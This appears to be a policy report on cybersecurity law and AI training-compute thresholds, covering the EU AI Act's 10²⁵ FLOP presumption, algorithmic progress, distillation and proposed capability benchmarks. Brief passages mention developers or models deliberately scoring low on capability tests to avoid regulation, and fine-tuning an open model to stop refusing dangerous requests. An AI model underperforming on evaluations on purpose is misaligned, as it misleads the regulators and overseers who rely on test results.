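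Access to the tools has been unequal. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected technology firms and critical infrastructure providers early access to Claude Mythos, a model that is strong at finding vulnerabilities. According to Skadden, OpenAI gave unrestricted access to its own new model only to verified security researchers. A small manufacturer could fairly have argued that these tools were not available to it. That argument is unlikely to hold for long, because ENISA expected in July that open-weight models might reach a similar level within nine to twelve months, which would be before the CRA's main duties begin.

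For small firms, repairing flaws is likely to remain harder than getting access to the tools that find them. A scan may cost little, but a company with three programmers cannot work through hundreds of findings while it develops its product. ENISA asks for more guidance and support for small firms, and expects some to move to cloud services, where a larger provider maintains the software. It also recommends scoring systems that rank flaws by how likely attackers are to exploit them. A small firm that repairs the most dangerous flaws first and records why it postponed the rest has a reasonable defence under a risk-based law.

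A recognised technical standard would help more. A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard officially cited for the CRA is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. As of July 2026, no product had such a standard, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), an unofficial guide. Without one, small firms have to work out for themselves what "effective" testing means, and a large competitor's legal department will do that better.

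### When stolen data was encrypted

Security laws also determine what a company must do after an attack. Under the GDPR, it must notify the data protection authority of a breach unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected, unless it had made the data unreadable to outsiders, for example by encrypting it. Most American breach laws contain a similar exception. The reasoning is that thieves can't use encrypted data without the key.

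Thieves can keep stolen encrypted data until somebody learns to decrypt it. Encrypting the company's own copy again with a better method does not protect the stolen copy.

In its *Guidelines 9/2022* on breach notification, the EDPB says that a company which did not have to notify at first must re-evaluate the risk if the encryption key is later compromised or a weakness in the encryption is found, and may then have to notify. The GDPR makes this re-evaluation easier by requiring companies to document every breach, including those they do not report, although it sets no period for keeping the records.

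Under American laws, the duty to notify people of a data theft tends to depend on the circumstances at the time of the theft. California requires notice when an unauthorised person acquires "unencrypted" personal information, or encrypted information together with a usable key. Encryption qualifies if it uses a method generally accepted in the field of information security, a standard that resembles the lowest of the three levels in the Kalkar decision. If the method was generally accepted on the day of the theft, its later failure does not seem to create a duty to notify anyone.

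Massachusetts's definition of encryption requires an algorithmic process of "128-bit or higher" that leaves a low probability of anyone reading the data without the key. Export law has also used key lengths as limits. Key length is a poor proxy for strength across different kinds of encryption, because a 128-bit key in one system can be far stronger than a 1,024-bit key in another.

RSA, a widely used system for exchanging keys and signing messages, needs long keys. Its security depends on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its two prime factors. The public record for factoring one of the RSA challenge numbers, which were published to test the system, had stood at 829 bits since 2020. In September 2026, people using AI coding agents raised it to 862 bits and then to 896.

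These results do not threaten the 2,048-bit keys now in common use, because the difficulty of breaking a key rises steeply with its length. Security standards had abandoned 1,024-bit keys years earlier, so a company still using them already fell short. The records matter more for old equipment and for data stolen long ago. Stored files are usually protected by other kinds of encryption, but a company may have encrypted the file key with a 1,024-bit RSA key. Thieves who took the files and the encrypted file key may become able to read the files if the record keeps rising.

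The announcement of 5 December is harder to act on. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency. Those standards are designed to resist quantum computers and use different mathematics.

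The statement does not identify the affected systems. A European company with an old record of an unreported theft is supposed to re-evaluate the risk when a weakness comes to light, but it cannot tell whether this weakness affects its data. For now it can reasonably keep its decision not to report the theft, because neither it nor the thieves are likely to know the details. It should at least find the record and check which encryption protected the files, so that it can act if the details become public.

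Companies have clearer guidance for the future. The US government has called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later. The two companies know about weaknesses that most others don't, so their timetable is not a fair measure of what Article 32 requires of a dentist. But a bank or hospital that now buys a system meant to keep records secret for twenty years would struggle to explain why it chose encryption that the government had publicly advised replacing.

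## What a training-compute threshold measures, and how its meaning drifts

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Lawmakers use it, like key length in encryption law, as a proxy for what worries them, which is what the finished model can do, such as help somebody attack a power grid or design a pathogen. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. American rules have used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

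When a training-compute threshold stays fixed, the kinds of models above and below it still change. Each year more models exceed the threshold, and the models below it become more capable. A regulator who looks at the growing list of covered models will think the threshold is too low, while one who looks at what the uncovered models can do will think it is too high.

### Why legislators chose compute

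*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that training compute is the most suitable measure for a regulator who wants to act before a model's release. Large training runs cost millions, so companies plan them carefully and can estimate the compute before they start. Capability tests, by contrast, need a finished model. Their results can change with small differences in a question's wording, and a company could design a model to do badly on them.

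Compute is also hard to reduce or hide. A developer that uses less of it with the same methods normally gets a weaker model, and cloud companies that rent out chips can check how much a customer used without seeing its code or data. Because compute costs money, a high threshold spares universities and start-ups. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million and 10²⁶ about $70 million.

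Training compute is linked to risk by a chain of three correlations. First, more compute reduces a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text. This relationship follows fairly regular curves, known as scaling laws. Second, models with lower loss tend to have more capabilities. Third, more capable models tend to be riskier, because people can misuse them in more ways and rely on them more heavily. Heim and Koessler accept that none of these correlations is perfect and call compute a very crude proxy for risk.

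The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that even where no statute sets a compute threshold, courts and regulators applying existing law might use compute as an indication of how risky a system is.

### Counting the operations

For most language models, a simple approximation gives the compute of the main training run:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (words and word fragments) in the training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. It performs about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

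Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

almost four times the EU's number. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, gives the same figure.

If a developer keeps the size of its model secret, an outsider may still be able to estimate the training compute from the hardware. An Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week, but chips spend part of their time waiting for data. If 10,000 of them averaged 40 per cent of full speed, they would reach 10²⁵ operations after about 13 weeks.

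Outsiders often know neither a model's size nor its hardware. Epoch AI then estimates the training compute from the model's scores on benchmarks, which are standardised tests. When it tried this on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B was trained with 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold, but the estimate from its scores was 1.5 × 10²⁵, which is above it.

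Even a developer with complete records has to know which operations count. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, lists questions that the early rules left open. Some models use only a few of their parts to process each token, and it was unclear whether training the other parts counts. The rules also did not explain how to treat a product made of several separately trained models. A firm that continues training another developer's published model may not know how much compute that developer used.

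Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first run on a large body of text. Fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows, had typically added about 1 per cent to the total, so they thought it wasn't worth remeasuring compute for every variant. The AI Act's recitals include the later stages as well.

### More models cross the line each year

Models above a fixed training-compute threshold can quickly stop being exceptional. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) counted two models above 10²³ FLOP in 2017, five by 2020, 32 by 2022 and 127 by October 2024.

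The EU's threshold is a hundred times higher, and no known model had exceeded it by the end of 2022. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many will do so by the end of 2028. It assumes that the world's AI computing power will grow about fourfold a year and that 30 to 40 per cent of it will be used to train released models. It divides this amount among models of different sizes in roughly the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives the median forecasts, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets.

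| End of year | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP runs to mid-2025 and contains 33 models. Epoch could not rule out another 22, so the forecast for the end of that year looks reasonable. For the higher threshold, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models by the start of 2027, or about ten if investment disappointed and about 80 if it boomed. The projection of 30 is close to Kumar and Manning's 24, but both forecasts extrapolate from the same Epoch database, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

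The counts involve a good deal of guesswork. Epoch considers its estimate precise for only nine of the 33 models and labels ten as speculative, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The counts also differ from the number of models for which companies have duties under the AI Act. Some of the counted models are not on sale in Europe, and video generators may not be general-purpose models. A company that modifies a covered model may also take on duties of its own, but neither forecast includes these modified versions.

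The growth comes mainly from the size of training runs. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate the largest run grows tenfold in about 17 months, so a threshold set at the size of the largest run is soon far below it. Chips have also become cheaper. Since 2023, a dollar has bought about 49 per cent more performance each year. A run that cost $7 million in 2024 would cost less than $3 million at the end of 2026, so the threshold now exempts fewer small companies.

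### The same capability from less compute

Researchers keep finding better model designs, training methods and data, so a given level of capability takes less training compute each year. This is usually called algorithmic progress, although better data may account for much of it. To measure it, researchers choose a level of performance and find the models that reached it with the least compute at successive dates. They have few models to work with, and the results vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that the fastest rate of improvement for a fixed amount of compute was sixteen times the slowest.

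The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study in which the compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell by a factor of two to six each year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho's best guess is a factor of ten, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate is between two and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests that the factor might be 60, but the median across the capability levels it examined was 16.

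Llama 3.1 405B can serve as an example. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, a model of the same capability needs

3.8 × 10²⁵ / *g*ᵗ

after *t* years. The table applies Ho's best guess and the ends of his range to December 2026, about 2.4 years after the release.

| Yearly improvement | Compute needed in December 2026 | Time until the need fell below 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 23 months |
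| 10× | 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP | 7 months |
| 50× | 3 × 10²¹ FLOP | 4 months |

At any of these rates, a developer can now match the 2024 model without reaching the EU's threshold. At the middle rate, the computing would cost about $100,000 even at 2024 prices.

Small developers may benefit less than these figures imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that help more at larger scales. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older design, to the Transformer, on which current language models are based. Ho reports that the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP, but 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If most progress is like this, models far below a threshold catch up more slowly than the average rate suggests. However, the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the conclusions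 about models of 10²³ FLOP are extrapolated.

Heim and Koessler advise against fixing this drift by regulating "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some reference date. Experts do not agree on which test of performance to use, and a regulator would need confidential information to check a company's figure. Ho's estimate is also so uncertain that the multiplier could be anywhere from 4 to 2,500 after two years.

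### Capability that the count can miss

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Ho cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities and needed only 3 per cent of the compute. If the same ratio held for a teacher trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, the student would need 3 × 10²⁴, less than a third of the EU's threshold. Adding the teacher's compute to the student's would catch such students, but it would also cover every small and harmless model trained on a large one's outputs. The student's developer may not know how much compute the teacher used, because another company may own the teacher and sell only access to it.

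Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to successful answers, has weakened the assumption that pre-training uses nearly all training compute. Companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning after 2024. A September 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* found that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker model, because it had concentrated on the later training of a smaller model. Compute used for reinforcement learning counts toward a threshold that covers all training, but not toward one that covers only pre-training. The formula with the factor of six also underestimates this compute, because it leaves out the operations the model performs to produce its attempts.

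No training threshold covers what happens after release. A model can use more computation when it runs, known as inference, by reasoning for longer before it answers or by producing many answers and selecting the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) illustrates the trade-off with figures that do not come from an experiment: a capability that would need 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately may need only 10²⁴ in one that uses these methods. The paper also found that no existing threshold regime attaches a duty to inference.

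Such a duty would be difficult to write. The user decides how much computation to use, so the same model can be more capable for one customer than for another. A total for the whole service would not help much either, since a million requests for recipes may take as many operations as one long cyberattack. More people can also afford to use more computation when they run a model. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of benchmark performance has fallen by a factor of five to ten each year.

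The threshold may speed up these changes. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that it gives developers another reason, besides cost, to use less compute. Heim and Koessler distinguish gradual progress in the field from deliberate evasion. They think evasion is hard because a developer cannot simply use less compute and keep the same capability. An efficient model below the threshold is exempt whatever the developer's motive.

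### Thresholds that follow the frontier

A legislature could keep the number of covered models roughly steady by defining the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning call this a frontier-connected threshold, where the frontier means the most compute-intensive models of the day. In their example, a regulator identifies the largest existing model at the start of each quarter, and every new model that quarter that is at least a tenth as large has to meet extra requirements.

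Their median forecast for such a rule is 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, which is steady enough that a regulator could plan its staffing. The 90 per cent range is 6 to 35. The forecast is steady partly because they assume that compute will be divided among large and small models as it was before 2024. Even then, the actual number varied, from seven models in 2020 to 19 in 2021 and 11 in 2023.

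xAI's Grok 4 had the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI. A threshold set at one-tenth of that would be about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B would fall below this threshold if it were released today, although it is well above the EU's fixed threshold.

Whether that is a good result depends on the danger the law is meant to address. Heim and Koessler consider models beyond the current frontier the most important to cover, because such models may have abilities that nobody has seen or predicted. A relative threshold suits that concern, since people have had years to study models with 2024-level abilities. But if the concern is a particular ability, such as guiding a novice through producing a pathogen, a model with that ability does not become safe when a competitor trains a larger one. It may become less dangerous as vaccines or screening improve, but the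 size of the largest training run is no evidence that they have.

Algorithmic progress makes this weakness worse. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year and the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold, models just below a threshold that rises with the frontier improve each year as much as they would with 50 times more compute. Under a fixed threshold, they would improve only as much as they would with ten times more.

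A relative threshold also makes one company's duties depend on what its rivals do. Many developers no longer publish how much compute they use, so the largest known training run may not be the largest. A regulator would have to collect the figures in confidence and announce the resulting threshold. A company planning a six-month run would not know what the threshold would be when the run finished.

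### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler propose using a compute threshold as a first filter to identify the few models that deserve a closer look, not to decide which safeguards a model needs. The developer of a model above the threshold would notify the regulator, test the model's capabilities and assess its risks, and the results would determine the safeguards. They accept requiring a few precautions from the start, such as protecting the model from theft, as long as the company can drop them if they prove unnecessary. A cheap, crude measure is acceptable here because a company whose model is included by mistake only has to do some reporting and testing. EU law on online platforms works similarly, requiring those with at least 45 million users to assess the risks they pose to society.

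Hooker, who headed the research lab of the AI company Cohere, doubts that compute is a reliable enough measure for choosing which models to regulate. Her main evidence is that small models increasingly beat large ones. On one public leaderboard, the average score of the best models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from 39 to 77 per cent in about two years. Llama 3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has 22 times as many parameters.

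This comparison overstates her case, because the thresholds count operations, not parameters. Meta trained its small model on about 15 trillion tokens, and Falcon's developer used about 3.5 trillion, so by the formula above, Falcon took only about five times as much compute. Falcon still performed worse, so the comparison supports her point, but less strongly than the parameter counts suggest.

Hooker also argues that nobody has justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over any other number. Scaling laws predict a model's loss well, but they don't reliably predict when a particular ability will appear, which is what lawmakers need to know. In 2023 an American executive order set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. One protein model soon used six times that much compute, apparently without being much riskier than its predecessors.

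Both papers regard compute as an imperfect proxy that needs other measures beside it. They differ mostly on how fast the proxy is getting worse. Both cite an estimate that improvements made after pre-training can help a model as much as five to 20 times more training compute would. Hooker took this as proof that the thresholds ignore much of what makes models dangerous. Heim and Koessler thought such improvements were unlikely to let a model skip several generations, and they expected that if compute stopped tracking risk, it would do so gradually. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended the thresholds on similar grounds, noting that the leading language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute.

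Developments since then have supported Hooker's view of the speed of change. In September 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch's index of capabilities has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this ability. GPT-5 then broke the pattern of each new leading model using more training compute than the last. Heim and Koessler were nonetheless right that developers would keep scaling up, and a threshold still identifies the largest new models before anybody has tested them. But falling below the threshold is now much weaker evidence that a model is harmless.

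Hooker would replace the fixed number with a ranking. Each year the regulator would examine the top 5 to 10 per cent of models on an index that combines compute with benchmark results and other signs of risk. She compares this to the EU's poverty line, which is 60 per cent of median income and so rises with wages. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a briefing for policymakers based on her essay, also recommends considering dynamic thresholds.

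Her proposal needs to define which models belong in the ranking, because people publish huge numbers of slightly altered models online, and the top tenth of them all would be far too many to examine. An index that includes benchmark results also can't be calculated until a model exists, so it cannot trigger precautions during training. And a model could leave the top group merely because others had improved, as it could under a frontier-connected threshold.

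### Regulating the developer

The law could instead attach duties to companies based on their yearly spending on AI research, total computing power or revenue. California already adds a revenue test to its compute threshold for some duties.

A threshold based on a company's total compute is less sensitive to how the company divides its work. Kumar and Manning assume that 60 per cent or more of the compute used for AI goes to purposes other than training released models, including experiments and the company's own use of its models. A company-wide threshold counts this compute, while a threshold for a single training run does not. Training GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 would not have taken OpenAI outside the law. A company that becomes more efficient usually uses the saved compute for further research, so its total need not fall. A company-wide threshold also suits duties that concern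 the whole organisation, such as protecting its models from theft or letting employees report dangers.

The main weakness of a threshold based on a company's revenue or spending is that it can miss small companies with powerful models. A start-up that distils a leading model may have little revenue and a modest budget, but its small size does not protect the people its model could harm. The threshold could also cover a large retailer that spends heavily on AI only to forecast sales. Companies could avoid it by moving their research into subsidiaries, unless the law counts the whole group's spending.

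The meaning of a spending threshold also drifts. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) observes that progress in hardware and software reduces the cost of reaching a given level of capability. If, each year, a dollar buys 49 per cent more chip performance and algorithms become ten times as efficient, a company that keeps its budget just under the limit gets the equivalent of about 15 times as much compute as the year before.

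A law that combines the two tests can cover fewer models than either test alone if both the model and its developer must exceed their thresholds, or more if exceeding one threshold is enough. In the second case, the law covers a distilled model from a large company but not the same model from a small one.

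## How the EU and American lawmakers set and revise compute thresholds

The EU's AI Act combines a moving definition with a fixed number. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, apply to those with "high-impact capabilities". Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", so the bar rises whenever a developer releases a better model. Article 51(2) sets a threshold that stays the same until someone changes it, under which a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have such capabilities.

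Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act describes the compute figure as an initial threshold and calls for adjustments as algorithms and hardware improve. Article 51(3) requires the European Commission to make these adjustments "when necessary" by delegated act, a measure that amends non-essential parts of a law under powers the law gives it. The Act sets no date for reviewing the threshold. By contrast, the Commission must check every year whether the Act's list of high-risk uses needs changing.

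The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) explain how it reads these provisions. They do not bind companies or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It expects the level of capability that counts as "most advanced" to change over time.

### A large model and an efficient one

The legal definition and the compute threshold can classify the same model differently, as two hypothetical models from December 2026 show. A European company trains the first with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and it performs about as well as the leading models of 2024. This model exceeds the threshold but does not meet the definition. Another company trains a small model on the outputs of a leading one, using only 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This second model is below the threshold, but it meets the definition because it equals the most advanced models on most tests.

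Under the European Commission's text of *Article 52*, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the compute threshold or of learning that it will. Companies will often have to do this before training ends. In the notification, the company may argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk, but it has to supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold. It does not accept promised safeguards as an argument, because in its view they reduce a risk that still exists. Until the Commission accepts the company's arguments, the company has to test the model, protect it against intruders, assess and mitigate its risks, and report serious incidents.

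Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a legal commentary, warns that it may be hard to prove that dangerous properties will not emerge in a model. This is an obstacle for a company that admits its model is among the most advanced but calls it harmless. A company whose model is two years behind has an easier case, since it can use benchmark scores to show the gap. But the word "exceptionally" fits that company's position poorly, because the exception may describe most models above 10²⁵ FLOP once dozens have passed that threshold. When no more than a handful had passed it, nearly all of them were among the most advanced.

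The procedure is less helpful to a provider whose model was at the frontier when the provider notified the Commission but has since fallen behind. Article 52 lets a provider argue against classification when it submits the notification. It also lets a provider request a reassessment after at least six months, but only if the Commission designated the model by an individual decision. If a model entered the class through the compute presumption, its provider has no express way to have it removed later, even if the model no longer meets the definition.

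The company with the small model may have to assess systemic risks without having to tell the Commission that the model exists. Classification under Article 51 depends on capabilities, and the compute figure is only one way to establish them. According to the guidelines, the duties apply as soon as a model meets the condition, but a footnote adds that for now only the compute threshold and a related rule for modified models trigger the duty to notify. The company also has no official test to check its position against, because the Commission has yet to specify the benchmarks. If a competitor releases a much stronger model in the spring, the small one may drop out of the class again, and both changes would be silent shifts.

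The Commission can remove the uncertainty by designating the model as a systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It would consider criteria such as the number of users, the training data, and the model's autonomy and access to tools. The company's duties would then start on the day the Commission informed it. The Commission must also publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models, so a designation should be public.

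But the Commission first has to find the model. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, points out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Its signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. Even a perfect compute check would not help the Commission find the small model, because the company's accurately reported figure is below the threshold.

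### What the guidelines count

The Act defines a general-purpose model by its generality and its ability to perform a wide range of tasks, without setting a compute threshold. The Commission added one in its 2025 guidelines. A model is presumed to be general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. This criterion is only indicative. For example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to transcribe speech meets it, but is not general-purpose if transcription is all it does well.

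The Commission based the 10²³ FLOP threshold on Recital 98, which says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general-purpose. It estimated the compute used to train eight models of roughly that size. The estimates ranged from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, and the model with the most parameters, 3.8 billion, took the least compute to train. One with 600 million parameters was above 10²³ because its developer had trained it on 36 trillion tokens. The threshold therefore reflects how much text developers used to train small models in about 2025, and that amount is changing. The Commission accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy and may in future use benchmarks for this threshold too.

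The guidelines also settle several counting questions that Hooker had identified as unresolved. A provider generally counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If it generates 100 samples of private training data and keeps the best ten, it counts the operations for all 100. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments, and the training of separate models used to score the main model's answers. The guidelines allow the estimate to be off by up to 30 per cent.

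Everything a provider does to a model after pre-training begins counts as development of the same model, even after release. A developer that used 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP before launch and adds 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning a year later will therefore pass the threshold. Providers just below the threshold have to keep tracking the compute they use after release.

A provider that trains a model by distillation need not count the compute used to train the teacher, which is why the small model in the example stays under the threshold. If the Commission removed that exclusion, the model would probably exceed the threshold, although the number in Article 51 would be the same. The Commission says its list of exclusions may change as technology evolves. It can revise the list by publishing new guidelines, which is less formal than changing the threshold through a delegated act, to which Parliament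 and the Council can object.

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. The threshold is relative because training a larger model on the same additional text takes more compute. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so its threshold is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

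If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a systemic-risk model, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations. A company that knew nothing about Llama's training would therefore become a provider with a quarter of the compute it would take if it knew the original figure, which gives modifiers a good reason to ask for it.

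The Commission concedes that few modifications are this large and describes the criterion as forward-looking. The criterion is a weak proxy for changes in risk, because a company can train an open-weight model to stop refusing dangerous requests with a tiny fraction of the original compute. Since the one-third figure is only indicative, the Commission could still treat such a company as a provider, with little warning.

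### The dispute over raising the number

In July 2025, before the duties applied, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted to raise the threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who has warned about the technology's dangers, also supported a revision, along with a way for companies to rebut the presumption. The Commission planned to brief the member states on 18 September. It preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider simplification of digital law because it could change the threshold by itself.

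The European Commission's simplification package of November 2025 left the AI Act's compute threshold unchanged. Armangau reports in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* that the industry group CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained that the proposal had missed an opportunity to raise an "outdated compute threshold".

An internal Commission note from early February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities for secondary legislation. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that the note gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk, though it was unclear whether this would delay them until 2027.

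If the Commission raises the number first, fewer companies will have duties they arguably should not have, because large models that have fallen behind the frontier will drop below the line. On Kumar and Manning's median forecasts, a move to 10²⁶ would cut the number of models above the line at the end of 2026 by about two thirds. But companies whose efficient models match the frontier with little compute will still escape duties they arguably should have, because only better criteria or benchmarks can identify those models.

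In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and governments had urged it to and tens of models were about to pass it. Bertuzzi described this as a conflict between adaptability and legal predictability. A company that planned its training run around 10²⁵ would welcome a higher threshold, so predictability is a poor reason not to raise it. Predictability is a better reason to be cautious about new benchmarks, which could cover companies that had relied on being below the threshold.

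The EU then amended the AI Act in July 2026, but in the European Commission's amended text of *Article 51* the presumption still begins at 10²⁵ FLOP. Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to enforce the provision with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 24 August its AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information, with additional questions for those with systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The member states' representatives met again on 18 November. Uuk's account of the meeting mentions a review of technological developments but no proposal to change the threshold.

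The Commission is enforcing a compute threshold that Recital 111 described as initial and that governments, industry and independent experts have all asked it to revise. Its duty to act "when necessary" allows it to wait, but it has become hard to argue that a revision is unnecessary, because the threshold is supposed to reflect the state of the art and Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run used about 50 times as much compute.

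### Measuring capability directly

The Commission collected ideas for an alternative. In October 2025 its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, published six studies by outside experts, including one on compute thresholds, one on a model's reach, and one on classifying modified models by how much their behaviour changes.

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) is the study most directly relevant to Article 3(64). It proposes combining a model's results on several benchmarks into one score and comparing that score with a chosen reference model's. The score does not depend on how much compute the developer used.

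To show how this works, they took more than 30 models and four tests. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions in many subjects, GPQA-diamond has hard science questions, MATH-level-5 has difficult mathematics problems and HumanEval has short programming tasks. They first put the results on a common scale, by subtracting each test's average and dividing by its spread. Then they applied principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, so this combination serves as a measure of general capability. With each result written as a fraction between 0 and 1, it comes to

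*S* = 2.60*M* + 3.27*G* + 2.30*A* + 1.98*H* − 5.25,

where *M*, *G*, *A* and *H* are the results on MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval. The reference model in the example, OpenAI's GPT-4o, scores 0.99. A model with results of 70, 45, 50 and 85 per cent scores about 0.87 and falls just short. Five more percentage points on the science questions would take it to 1.04, above the line.

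Most developers would not have to run every test. In the illustration, the first step excludes models that score below 65 per cent on MMLU-Pro, and the next excludes those that score below 40 per cent on the science questions and 45 per cent on the mathematics. Only the remaining models would take the more expensive tests, which would include longer programming and machine-learning tasks that the models carry out as agents.

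A developer might deliberately do badly on the tests. Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid training on the test questions and use the regulator's result if the regulator gets a much higher score with the same method. They also expect developers to avoid low scores to protect their reputations. That is persuasive for published tests, since companies use them to advertise their models, but less so for private tests that a regulator might add to prevent cheating.

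The method would classify the small model in the earlier example correctly, and it would stop covering the large one if the regulator chose a recent enough reference model. It has two drawbacks that compute does not. First, like Hooker's index, it gives no final result before training, so regulators would still need the compute figure for early warnings. Second, the formula can no longer distinguish between the leading models once they approach 4.90, the score for perfect results on all four tests. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend replacing exhausted tests and updating the threshold every six months. They thought HumanEval might have been exhausted by May 2025.

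The proposal also leaves the central decision, the choice of reference model, to the regulator. If the reference remained GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, the test would measure a fixed level of capability, contrary to the Commission's reading of the Act. If the regulator replaces it regularly, models will leave the class as others improve, as under any relative threshold. Still, each replacement would have a date and a stated threshold, so a company could look up whether its model was covered in a given month, which the definition alone does not allow. That would be a considerable improvement, though a delegated act every six months would be unusually fast for EU legislation.

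### 10²⁶ in the United States

American lawmakers have mostly used a fixed threshold, ten times as high as the EU's. It first appeared in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The number was provisional, since the Secretary of Commerce was to define the technical conditions and update them regularly, but it had not changed when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

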